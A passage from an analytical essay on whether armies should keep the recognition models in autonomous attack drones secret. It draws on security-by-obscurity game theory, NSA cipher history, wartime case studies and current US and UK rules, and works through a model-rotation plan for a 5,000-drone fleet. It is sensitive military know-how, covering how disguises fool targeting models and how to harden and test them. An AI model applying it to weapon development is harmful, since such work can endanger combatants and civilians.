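Swire explains when secrecy stops working but does not model who would examine an open system. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model this as a game between malicious hackers and honest researchers. Each player chooses whether to search an open or a closed system for flaws. Searching the open system is free, while searching the closed one costs *k* because the owner hides how it works or threatens to sue. If an honest researcher is the first to find a flaw, the researcher reports it so that the owner can fix it, whereas a malicious hacker who finds it first exploits or sells it.

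If *n* people search the same system, the chance that person *i* finds a flaw first is

p<sub>i</sub> = w(s<sub>i</sub>) / (w(s<sub>1</sub>) + … + w(s<sub>n</sub>))

where s<sub>i</sub> is that person's skill and the function *w* turns skill into a weight that rises with it. With three searchers whose weights are 3, 1 and 1, the most skilled has a 60% chance and the others 20% each.

A system with fewer searchers offers each of them a better chance, so a closed system may be worth its cost. In the simplest version, with one open system, one closed system and two players, a player picks the closed system if

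V × (chance in the closed system − chance in the open system) > k

where V is the player's reward for finding a flaw. Suppose *k* is 10, a flaw is worth 100 to a malicious hacker and 20 to an honest researcher, and the closed system improves either player's chance by 30 percentage points. The hacker gains 30 for a cost of 10 and enters. The researcher gains 6 for the same cost and stays with the open system. Skill makes no difference to this result, because Park and Park give both groups the same range of skills. Closed systems attract malicious hackers simply because they have more to gain.

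Park and Park prove that in this two-player game, if the malicious reward is at least twice *k*, any flaw found in the closed system is more likely to have a malicious finder than one found in the open system. They then extend the result to many players and many systems. If β is the share of all searchers who are malicious, then in every equilibrium where somebody searches a closed system,

malicious share in closed systems > β > malicious share in open systems.

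The shares weight each system by its value. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. With enough searchers, and if malicious hackers are more likely to have very large rewards, a closed system is also more likely overall than an open one to have a flaw found first by a malicious hacker. Even a small average number of searchers per system makes it likely that somebody looks at a given one. If the average is five, the chance that nobody looks is under 0.7%.

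This result is the first formal support for a belief that security researchers had mostly justified by experience. Park and Park present it as an answer to companies that defend secrecy, including AI companies. They model only the benefit of honest people finding flaws first, so their result doesn't cover other arguments against secrecy, such as the worry that it makes owners careless.

### A weapon has few honest examiners

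The inequality gives the direction of openness's effect but not its size, and for a weapon the effect may be small. Suppose that 95% of the people able and willing to examine a drone's model work for the enemy. In the version of the game where everyone can search as many systems as they like, a malicious searcher finds the flaw first in an open system with probability β, here 95%. Closing the system can raise this to at most 100%, so openness improves the owner's odds by at most five percentage points. If only half the searchers were malicious, it could improve them by up to 50 points.

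β is hard to know for weapon models because armies don't publish them. Researchers might be eager to study one, as Nasr and colleagues studied Gmail's file-type model. But honest researchers in Park and Park's account mostly want to make systems safer, and many who would help protect people's email would not want to help a drone find its targets. Export rules might also stop foreign researchers from taking part, and an army may have little reason to trust those who do.

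The game also assumes that at least some honest researchers can examine an open system without effort or expense. Park and Park acknowledge that their result does not automatically hold if everyone has to spend a little effort or money, although they think open systems would still be safer in practice. They justify the assumption partly on the grounds that people often find software flaws by accident. But only the crews who launch a missile and the people it is aimed at are likely to find a flaw in its seeker this way.

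Two further assumptions fit a weapon badly. Park and Park do not model what happens after somebody finds a flaw, so a discovery by an honest finder counts as a success even if the repair takes months. They also count only who finds a flaw first, not when. They therefore treat a closed weapon whose flaw the enemy finds after eight months the same as an open one whose flaw the enemy finds on the first day. For an army that replaces its model every six months, the eight-month delay would be enough protection.

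Evidence from civilian software suggests that the delay has value there too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that researchers disclosed publicly with flaws they disclosed only to a limited audience. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and to more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The paper covers the publication of known flaws, not designs, so it does not contradict Park and Park. But a university group would be publishing a flaw if it described a disguise that fooled a published drone model.

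An army can get some of the benefit of scrutiny by choosing who examines its model. In Park and Park's game, searching a closed system takes honest and malicious searchers the same effort. An army could give an allied test team the weights, while the enemy would still have to capture a drone. That effort would then discourage only the enemy, which would remove the effect that makes closed systems dangerous in the game. The team could also start work months before the first launch.

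Allied teams are few, though, and they may share the owner's habits. If two allied teams compete with three enemy laboratories of equal skill, the contest formula gives the allies a 40% chance of finding a given flaw first. Their head start should raise that chance. But they may test vehicles that look like their own, while the enemy tests every cover it can find in its depots.

Armies can also invite wider scrutiny of a training method without releasing any weights. Researchers could apply the method to photographs of civilian cars and try to fool the resulting model. Public testing of this kind has exposed defences that only appeared to work. The enemy would learn how the army trains its models, but Fenaux and colleagues found that hiding whether a classifier is defended lowered its error by at most about one percentage point.

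### What real enemies cannot work out

Some theorists think Kerckhoffs's principle overestimates the enemy. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, points out that Shannon wanted ciphers to resist an attacker with unlimited computing power, while modern cryptographers assume limited power and accept a cipher if breaking it would take too long. But they still assume that the attacker will find any practical method of attack that exists. Pavlovic compares this attacker to an all-powerful programmer and asks why attackers' ingenuity shouldn't have limits as well.

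Pavlovic proposes making programs whose logic is hard to reconstruct, by analogy with calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. If this worked, understanding a captured program might take so long that its owner could rely on the delay. The proof by Barak and his colleagues does not rule out such a delay. Pavlovic says the idea would be a powerful tool "if achieved".

Pavlovic's argument suits some parts of a weapon better than others. The Ukrainian researchers who spend months reconstructing a circuit are short of equipment and expertise, as he supposes attackers are. Obscure code might also delay an enemy trying to get a readable weights file out of a locked computer. Once the enemy has the file, though, their limited ingenuity gives the owner little protection, because anybody can download programs that search for adversarial examples.

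Pavlovic also objects that the usual definitions of security let attackers probe the system, while the system learns nothing about them. He illustrates this with a game in which two players hold territories with borders of equal length and have equal forces to spread along them. Each player can see every point on a straight line between two places in their own territory. If the attacker's territory curves round part of the defender's, the attacker can see the defender's next move there, but the defender discovers the attacker's move only when the border shifts.

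Similarly, an enemy that captures a drone intact can study it for weeks, and the owner gets no sign of this until its drones start to miss. A Molniya with no radio link cannot even send back evidence of a miss. Pavlovic proposes that defenders study the attacker in turn. For an army, that could mean filming attacks with a separate drone and photographing enemy vehicles to see which covers they use. Satellite images revealed the tyres on Russia's bombers, so an army can sometimes spot a new disguise before losing many weapons to it.

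### Showing a weapon without revealing how it works

Secrecy also has a political disadvantage, because a government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon that the enemy has never heard of. Green and Long (2017) begin *Invisible Doomsday Machines* with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine built to deter nuclear attack fails because nobody has announced it. In *Conceal or Reveal*, they describe a trade-off for states in long peacetime rivalries, which gain political advantage by revealing a secret capability but risk losing its effect in war. They expect a state to reveal a capability more often when it can be duplicated and when the state doubts that the adversary could produce a countermeasure, whereas many scholars had argued that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities.

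By the second test, armies should usually hide the weights of a recognition model, because anyone can get the paint and plastic sheeting to fool it. The first test gives a less clear answer. An army could safely reveal one model only if the models it holds in reserve do not share its weaknesses. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a response to Green and Long, discusses the danger that revealed technology will spread. For a mass-produced drone, this danger hardly depends on any announcement, since the enemy can copy the drones that land in its territory.

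Armies can also reveal that a weapon works while keeping its details secret. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how the United States did this with several programmes, including the F-117 stealth aircraft. The Air Force flew the F-117 in secret from 1981 and released a photograph in 1988. Iraqi air defences shot none down in the 1991 war, although the aircraft's shape had been public for more than two years. Serbian forces shot one down in 1999. The photograph gave Iraqi crews little they could use, whereas a model's weights let an enemy calculate a disguise that would fool the model.

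A crisis may be the right time to reveal a weapon. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen identifies three reasons a state might show a secret capability: to substitute for attacking, to make a confrontation less risky, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A state could do all three by demonstrating a drone swarm on a test range, without releasing the model. If the targets were the state's own trucks, the enemy would learn little about which disguises work.

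### A torpedo too secret to test

Secrecy can also prevent an army or navy from finding its own mistakes. Between the world wars, the US Navy developed the Mark 6 exploder, which set off a torpedo when it sensed the magnetic field of a ship above it. An explosion under the keel can break a ship's hull, and warships had little armour there. In 1926 the Navy fired two torpedoes fitted with an early version at an old submarine. One failed to explode and the other sank the submarine. The Navy did not fire the finished exploder with a live warhead at a ship before the United States entered the Second World War.

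Submarine crews practised with an older exploder, and few people outside the Navy's torpedo station knew the new one existed. The Navy wrote a manual but locked it in a safe instead of printing it. When the war began, officers relied on a device that most of them had never used.

They had to separate three faults. The torpedoes ran about 3 metres too deep, as crews in Australia showed in June 1942 by firing them through a fishing net. Once the Navy corrected the depth, more of the magnetic exploders went off too early, partly because the Earth's magnetic field near the equator differs from the field off the US coast, where the station had done much of its work. Admiral Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic part in June 1943. Torpedoes then had to hit the ship to explode, and the mechanical firing pin often jammed on a direct hit. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired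 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese ship, and most of them hit without exploding. Crews and engineers found the cause by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropping others from a crane. Reliable torpedoes reached the submarines about 21 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Secrecy was one of several causes. Torpedoes were expensive, and the Navy's leadership offered an old destroyer as a target only if nobody used a live warhead. The bureau in charge also resisted complaints from submarine crews for months. But secrecy kept the exploder away from the people most likely to notice its faults, and it gained the Navy very little. Germany already knew how to use a ship's magnetic field, and its own magnetic torpedoes failed badly off Norway in 1940.

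The Navy could have hidden the exploder from its enemies and still let its own crews fire it at old ships. In Park and Park's terms, it made examination harder for honest searchers at a time when no malicious searcher was close to having a copy. The same could happen with a recognition model if only the supplier's engineers may see its test results. A drone's faults may also hide one another, as the torpedo's did. If a drone fails to destroy a truck, its crew cannot easily tell whether the navigation drifted, the model failed to recognise the truck or the warhead didn't go off, and a drone without a radio link leaves them no record.

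### What lawyers and allies need to know

A military lawyer faces a similar problem. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. For a drone that selects its own target, the lawyer needs to know which objects the model recognises, how often it mistakes other objects for them, and under what conditions the testers measured this. If the lawyer has no clearance for the test reports, or the supplier treats the model as a trade secret, the review may rest on the supplier's description. Frequent retraining makes the review harder, because a model retrained on the same images can behave differently, and states have not agreed how large a change calls for a new review.

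The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, so other governments usually can't check them, though capturing a weapon sometimes makes this possible. Russia had published no list of the Molniya's target types, but Ukrainian officials say they found propane tanks among them. That detail could help an investigator judge the attack that killed three people at Zaporizhzhia.

Allies need some of the same information for their own safety. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad. Allies who know such rules in advance can compare them with the way their own aircraft fly. If they had a drone's recognition model, they could test it on photographs of their own trucks to see whether the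 drone would attack them.

Governments often refuse that kind of access. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the American F-35 fighter programme unless it received enough technical information to operate the aircraft independently. The two governments reached an agreement that year, but in 2009 an American official said that no partner would receive the aircraft's full source code.

Owners have a practical reason for refusing to share their models with allies, since each copy they hand over could leak. If each holder has a 2% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten holders leaks it is about 18%. An owner could instead keep a copy in its own laboratory and let allies send photographs to test it. The allies would learn whether the model mistakes their trucks for targets, but they would have to trust the owner to load the same model on the drones.

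## How do armed forces combine known designs with secrecy?

Makers of military cipher machines assume the enemy will capture one, but they classify the machines anyway. David Boak explained why in 1966, in lectures to new employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. Officials declassified most of the first volume of the lectures in 2015.

### A lost machine and a stolen key

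Boak (1973), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, told his audience that a machine's security lay in its keys, which the agency called variables, and not in its wiring. This is Kerckhoffs's second requirement. Boak's reason was that the machines had to stay useful for 15 to 20 years, and in that time units get overrun, aircraft crash in hostile territory and people defect. The agency could not afford to replace 25,000 KL-7 machines each time the enemy obtained one.

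The machines' users asked why they still had to pay for guards and vaults. Boak replied that machines sometimes partly fail and send out faulty key before anyone notices, and that operators make mistakes. An enemy who understands the machine is more likely to be able to exploit either problem. Keys are also lost or seen by unauthorised people, which the agency recorded 325 times in the 1972 fiscal year, and a stolen key is of little use to someone who does not know how the machine works. Boak thought the most important reason for secrecy was that codebreakers generally cannot begin until they have discovered the basic process. He gave one more reason for classifying some machines, but the censors removed it.

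All of these reasons concern secrecy as an added layer that helps when the first layer fails. Most of them apply to the lock on a drone's model. A tired crew may load the same key into a whole batch, and an enemy who doesn't know how the lock works may never notice the mistake. The reason Boak ranked highest hardly applies to the model itself, because an enemy can start work on a disguise with a surrogate model. The drone's model also lacks the strong first layer that a cipher machine has.

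The KL-7 cipher machine used secrets with different lifespans. Operators changed its main settings daily, while the NSA kept the wiring of its rotors, the wheels that scrambled each letter, in use for one to eight years. The classified parts could be removed, so nobody had to guard the rest of the machine. A drone could follow the same pattern, with a public autopilot, model weights that stay secret for weeks and a launch key that lasts for one flight.

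Two techniques limited the damage from lost keys. Supersession meant replacing keys on a schedule, usually every 24 hours. Compartmentation meant giving different keys to groups that did not need to communicate, so a loss in the Pacific would not expose units in Europe. In 1965 an aircraft crashed with about a ton of key material on board. Boak called the effect on security negligible, because the agency replaced the lost material before anyone had used it.

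Boak also warned against protection that people avoid using. The agency's system for authenticating radio messages, TRITON, gave an impostor a 1 in 56 chance of guessing the right reply. Users found it too intricate and seldom used it, so the agency decided to replace it with a simpler system that gave an impostor a 1 in 26 chance. A drone's lock could fail in the same way if crews under fire have to type in a long key for every launch.

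### Skipjack, a secret cipher that did not need secrecy

The NSA also classified a cipher that it believed would remain secure if published. Skipjack encrypted text in 32 steps with an 80-bit key. The agency built it into tamper-resistant chips, including the Clipper chip for telephones, which the US government announced in April 1993. The chips added a data field to each call that let officials with legal authority recover the key.

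The government invited five outside experts to examine the classified design of the Skipjack cipher. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on hiding the algorithm, and their analysis assumed that an attacker knew it. They gave two reasons for keeping it secret. Anyone with the design could build devices that used the strong cipher without the field that gave police access to messages, and the design would reveal techniques that the NSA used in ciphers for classified information.

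The outsiders had about a month, too little time to repeat the NSA's evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year. They mostly reviewed the agency's process and ran some tests of their own. The public had to trust their conclusions. When the standards institute NIST (1994) published the chip's federal standard, it acknowledged that nearly all comments from industry and individuals had opposed adoption, partly because the algorithm was secret.

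According to the Crypto Museum, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the access field in 1994. The cipher had been classified partly to stop users from evading the police, but classifying it did not prevent this because the weakness was in the scheme around the cipher.

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. According to Schneier (1998), in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*, the agency wanted a software version of Fortezza, its encryption card for computers, and could not have one while the cipher was classified. The official announcement, which Young (1998) posted to a mailing list, limited the release to Skipjack and a companion algorithm for exchanging keys. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) published their first findings, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, the next day, after several hours of work. By 1999 cryptographers could break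 a version with 31 of the 32 steps faster than by trying every key. Nobody has published such an attack on the whole cipher.

A design can meet Kerckhoffs's principle even if its owner keeps it secret for other reasons, as the NSA did with Skipjack. Outsiders could discover only after publication that the cipher's safety margin was thin, but it remained unbroken. Skipjack didn't need secrecy to be secure, whereas an army that published an ordinary undefended image-recognition model would be giving up protection.

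### Drones over North Vietnam

Armed forces can rarely measure the value of a secret, but American reconnaissance drones in the Vietnam War allow a rough estimate. Boak (1981) recounts that by late 1966 only about half of the drones sent over North Vietnam came back. Each cost about $500,000. American officers doubted that the defenders could do so well without knowing in advance when and where the drones would arrive.

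A security team traced the leak to a voice link between two air bases. Staff used it to pass flight plans in a weak code, sometimes more than a week ahead. To check, the team altered some messages. The Americans then put secure cipher machines on the link, and losses fell starting the next day.

A few months later, losses suddenly rose again. The team concluded that the enemy was now using unchanging call signs to recognise the aircraft that launched the drones. The Americans changed the call signs, and losses fell for a few weeks. Finally, they installed secure voice radios in the aircraft. By the end of the programme, the enemy was shooting down one or two drones a year, compared with two or three a week at the start.

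Boak acknowledged that the drones had also become more manoeuvrable and that the Americans were jamming more radars, so secrecy does not explain the whole improvement. But the timing suggests that the enemy needed a few months to replace one source of information and only weeks to work out the new call signs, which they could do by listening. The Americans discovered each leak from their loss rate. One-way attack drones don't return, so their owner can track how many are shot down only by filming the attacks.

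### Settings saved for war

Armed forces also hide ways of using equipment that the enemy already knows well. A wartime reserve mode is a setting or procedure, such as a radar frequency or pulse pattern, that a force avoids using in peacetime so that the enemy first encounters it in war. The enemy may have recorded the radar's ordinary signals for years. American doctrine applies the term to sensors, communications, navigation aids, weapons and countermeasures.

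According to Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded an American F-35 wing, one of its aircraft flying near Ukraine in early 2022 detected a Russian-made air-defence system that intelligence officers had already located, but could not identify it. Andrle thought the system might have been operating in a reserve mode that the Americans had not seen before. An F-35 identifies radars by comparing their signals with a stored library, so an unfamiliar signal affects it much as tyres on a bomber affect an image-recognition model.

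Britain's use of Window, metallic strips that bombers dropped to fill German radar screens with false echoes, shows what a withheld measure can achieve. The British had it ready in 1942 but kept it back for more than a year, partly because they feared Germany would copy it. German engineers had developed the same idea and were holding it back for the same reason. When the British first used Window, over Hamburg in July 1943, they lost 12 of 791 bombers, about 1.5%. They had lost about 6% in earlier raids on the city.

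The advantage shrank as Germany changed its fighter tactics and introduced the SN-2 radar, which the existing strips did not affect. In July 1944 a German crew mistakenly landed a night fighter carrying an SN-2 in England. Within about two weeks British bombers were dropping strips of the right length. The British could respond this quickly because the countermeasure was only strips of foil. An army that needs only paint or sheeting to fool a model might move nearly as fast.

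Delaying the use of Window also left bomber crews without available protection for over a year. The case for waiting depends on how much surprise is worth. Boak cites Barton Whaley, who compared 167 battles. The side that achieved surprise inflicted an average of 14.5 casualties for each one it suffered, compared with 1.7 in battles without surprise. After Whaley removed the extreme cases, the ratios were more than 5 to 1 with surprise and about 1 to 1 without it. Commanders who achieve surprise may also be better commanders, so surprise probably does not account for the whole gap. Whaley believed that deception produces surprise more reliably than secrecy does.

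### A model kept off the drones

An army could keep a trained recognition model in reserve and load it when the enemy learns to fool the current one. The reserve model would be like an emergency replacement key, except that some disguises that fooled the old model may also fool the new one. Developers can find out how many by testing disguises built for the old model on the new one.

A reserve model has to stay off the drones. If a radar's software contains the wartime setting, an enemy who captures the radar may find it, just as an enemy who captures a drone may find a second model in its storage. Crews should receive the model file only when they need it.

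The other risk of secrecy is a lack of testing, as with the US Navy's Mark 6 torpedo exploder. Radar crews face a similar difficulty because they can't properly test a reserve mode without transmitting, and the enemy may be listening. A model is easier to test in secret because engineers can run it in a laboratory on video that earlier drones or reconnaissance aircraft recorded over the front. This video shows real mud, smoke and camouflage.

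However, recorded video does not change when the drone steers. A drone that turns towards a truck sees it from a new angle, and a model that works on the recording may lose the truck halfway through the dive. The army can check this by flying the reserve model against captured enemy vehicles on a guarded range. Some failures will still appear only in combat, so it would be sensible to send the first reserve drones out in a small batch with an observer drone, and to switch fully to the reserve model once the results look normal.

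### What current rules ask for

The US Defense Department bases its rules for captured equipment on "critical program information", meaning the parts of a system, including onboard algorithms, that give US forces a technical advantage that would weaken if an enemy obtained them. A 2015 instruction requires programme managers to identify and protect these parts. A companion directive from the same year sets the anti-tamper policy, which aims to prevent or delay exploitation of this information and to slow an enemy who wants to develop countermeasures, copy the technology or alter the system. By naming delay as an aim, the department accepts that it will lose some equipment and some secrets.

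The anti-tamper policy requires no protection for a drone's model if the programme decides at the first step that the model is ordinary commercial software. That decision may be reasonable for the architecture, which the enemy can often look up, but mistaken for weights that the enemy could use to learn how to hide a truck from the drone.

In July 2025 the department issued its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* to help the owners of AI systems adapt its standard security controls to risks such as inputs that fool a model and theft of the model itself. Officials still decide how much risk a given drone may carry. In September 2025 the department announced a new framework for managing cyber risk, with more automation and continuous monitoring, though such monitoring suits servers better than captured drones. Congress went further in the defence act for 2026, which instructed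 the department to write a policy on the security of all its AI systems.

NIST, which wrote the Clipper chip's standard, later advised in its 2008 guide to server security that security "should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components". Yet its 2021 guide to building systems that keep working under attack lists 14 techniques, including unpredictability and deception, which covers hiding important parts from the attacker. The two guides are consistent if the owner uses hiding as an added layer. Another technique on the list, non-persistence, means keeping data or services only for as long as they are needed, such as a launch key that disappears when the drone loses power.

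The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle for weapons that select their own targets. Developers must test whether these weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. When drones are sent out in thousands, a realistic adversary will have captured one, so a strict reading would call for white-box tests. The directive does not use that term, and a lenient tester might count only countermeasures that the enemy has already tried. The weapons must also complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions.

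Britain's defence ministry published five principles for military AI in 2022, including that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. A 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, turns the principles into duties for the people who develop and use these systems. A project team needs evidence that its system is secure, and could hardly satisfy the principle by pointing out that the enemy has not seen the model. The principle does not mention captured equipment, so the team has to work out what "secure" means for a drone the enemy has captured.

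Programmes that buy cheap drones in bulk have different priorities. In July 2025 the US defence secretary told the armed forces to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, rather than durable property. Later that year the Pentagon launched the Drone Dominance Program, which planned to begin with about 30,000 attack drones at roughly $5,000 each and eventually order 150,000 at about $2,300. The published targets cover numbers, prices and delivery but not protection for a recognition model, although unpublished contract terms may cover it. American law also restricts Chinese-made components in military drones, but this protects the supply of parts rather than the secrets an enemy could recover from a wreck.

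Price alone does not justify leaving a model unprotected. The Jetson Orin modules in Russian drones already support encrypted storage and secure boot, so their builders could have used both without buying another part. They would still have needed engineers to set up the protection, a way to deliver keys to crews, and a plan for drones that fail to start. Those costs are mostly the same for 500 drones as for 50,000. Larger orders therefore make protection cheaper per drone, and they also leave more wrecks for an enemy to examine.

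### A design for 5,000 drones

Suppose an army buys 5,000 drones to attack trucks and launches 500 a month for ten months. The enemy captures one in every 200 intact, so it collects about 25 drones, or two or three a month. The army has to decide what to protect, how long the protection must last and how often to replace the model.

An armed force should protect the weights with encrypted storage and secure boot, and have the crew load a separate key into each drone's working memory just before launch. It should not spend money on hiding the hardware, autopilot or architecture, which the enemy will learn from the first wreck. Each drone should carry only the terrain images and target data for its own flight, and drones in storage should hold no weights. If these measures still leave one captured drone in five readable, perhaps because its battery was connected when the enemy found it, the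 enemy gets about five readable drones in ten months.

Suppose also that the enemy needs two months after its first readable capture to design a disguise and put it on its trucks. If the army replaces the model every *R* months, the enemy needs *C* months to respond, and it makes *λ* readable captures a month, then each version faces a prepared enemy for an average of

(R − C) − (1 − e<sup>−λ(R − C)</sup>)/λ

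months, or not at all if *R* is no longer than *C*. The second term is the average time the enemy loses while waiting for a readable capture. The table converts the result into drones, with *λ* at 2.5 without protection and 0.5 with it.

| Models used over ten months | Drones that face a prepared enemy, weights unprotected | Drones that face a prepared enemy, weights protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 3,020 |
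| 2, one after the other | 2,600 | 1,450 |
| 4, all in use throughout | 3,200 | 1,470 |
| 4, one after the other | 430 | 115 |
| 5, one after the other | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the model helps more than locking it. If a single model is used for ten months, locking it saves only about 800 drones, because the enemy has plenty of time to find a wreck from which it can read the model. Using four models in succession, which Boak calls supersession, works much better than using the same four together, which he calls compartmentation. Retiring a version makes the enemy's work on it useless, while a version that stays in use remains worth attacking. Mixing versions within a group of drones would still make them less likely to all miss the same truck.

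Using four models in succession seems reasonable. Each would serve for eleven weeks, so a lock that holds for about three months is enough. Five models would do better in theory, but each new model needs its own tests, and the advantage disappears if the enemy works faster than expected. If the enemy needs one month instead of two, using four models leaves about 2,200 drones facing a prepared enemy if the models are unlocked and 890 if they are locked. The lock therefore helps most when the army has overestimated how long the enemy will take.

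A disguise built for one model can also fool others, which these figures ignore. If a disguise works 90% of the time against the model it was built for and 35% against the others, as in the Gmail experiment, disguised trucks would fool about 36% of this fleet, compared with about 77% of a fleet with one unprotected model. Only a model that is harder to fool would lower the 36% much further.

The army also needs to know when the enemy has learned to counter its current model. Observer drones could film about 100 attacks a week. If the usual success rate is 60%, chance alone would rarely push a week's result below 50%, so a fall to 45% should prompt the army to load the next model early. The army therefore needs to finish testing each model before the previous one is due to be replaced.

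### The test, and what happens when the model is fooled

Before the army fields a version of the model, it should give a separate team everything the enemy could recover, including the weights, and a month to defeat the model with paint, nets and sheeting. Testers should then fly drones over real trucks in the team's best disguises, varying the trucks, places and light. The model has to recognise the truck in at least 59 of 100 passes to show, with about 95% confidence, that it recognises trucks disguised this way more than half the time.

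A current model might well fail, since full repaints defeated the detectors that Fang and colleagues tested even when the attacker had no access to the weights. An army could still field a model that failed, but it would know that secrecy was its main defence and should plan to use those drones quickly. It could also train the next version on the disguises that succeeded.

Attacking the wrong vehicle may kill civilians, which is worse than wasting a drone by missing a truck. The team should also try to make the model mistake a bus or an ambulance for a target, since an enemy with the weights could paint decoys that attract the drones. If the model makes no such mistake in 300 passes, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. If each drone flies over ten civilian vehicles, a 1% rate would send up to 480 of the 5,000 drones at the wrong target. Ruling out a rate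 of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free passes, and even that rate could mean 50 wrong attacks.

Restricting where and when the drone can attack reduces this harm whether or not the model improves. The drone should be able to attack only inside a zone and time window that its crew sets before launch, and should disarm itself outside them. If drones in the zone meet a civilian vehicle on one flight in ten, a 1% error rate would cause about five wrong attacks across the fleet. The drone should not rely on satellite navigation alone to stay within the zone, because the enemy can send false signals. It can also check its position against its terrain images.

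A second sensor, such as a heat camera, can force the enemy to fool two models. Suppose that a disguise fools the ordinary camera's model 90% of the time and the heat camera's model 30% of the time, independently. If the drone attacks when either model reports a truck, the truck escapes 27% of the time. If both models must report a truck, it escapes 93% of the time, but mistaken attacks are much rarer. An army could accept either report in an evacuated zone near the front and require both wherever civilians might be present.

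The two models may not fail independently, however. Boak described a Navy cipher transmitter, the KW-37, that ran three identical key generators and used the output of any two that matched. During testing, sailors removed the same circuit board from two of them. Those two generators then produced the same wrong output, so the transmitter used it, and the alarm identified the only working generator as broken. A net that blocks both light and heat could defeat a drone's two sensors together, so the test team should test the drone against one.

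Human confirmation prevents many of the remaining mistakes. A pilot who sees the drone's video can pick the target before the last few hundred metres, as Ukrainian pilots do with the Lupynis, and is unlikely to mistake a painted bus for a tank. But the drone then needs a radio link for most of its flight, and the enemy can detect and jam that link. An army could require confirmation outside the emptied zone and program drones to abandon the attack if they lose the link there. It would then lose some drones to jamming before they reached a target.
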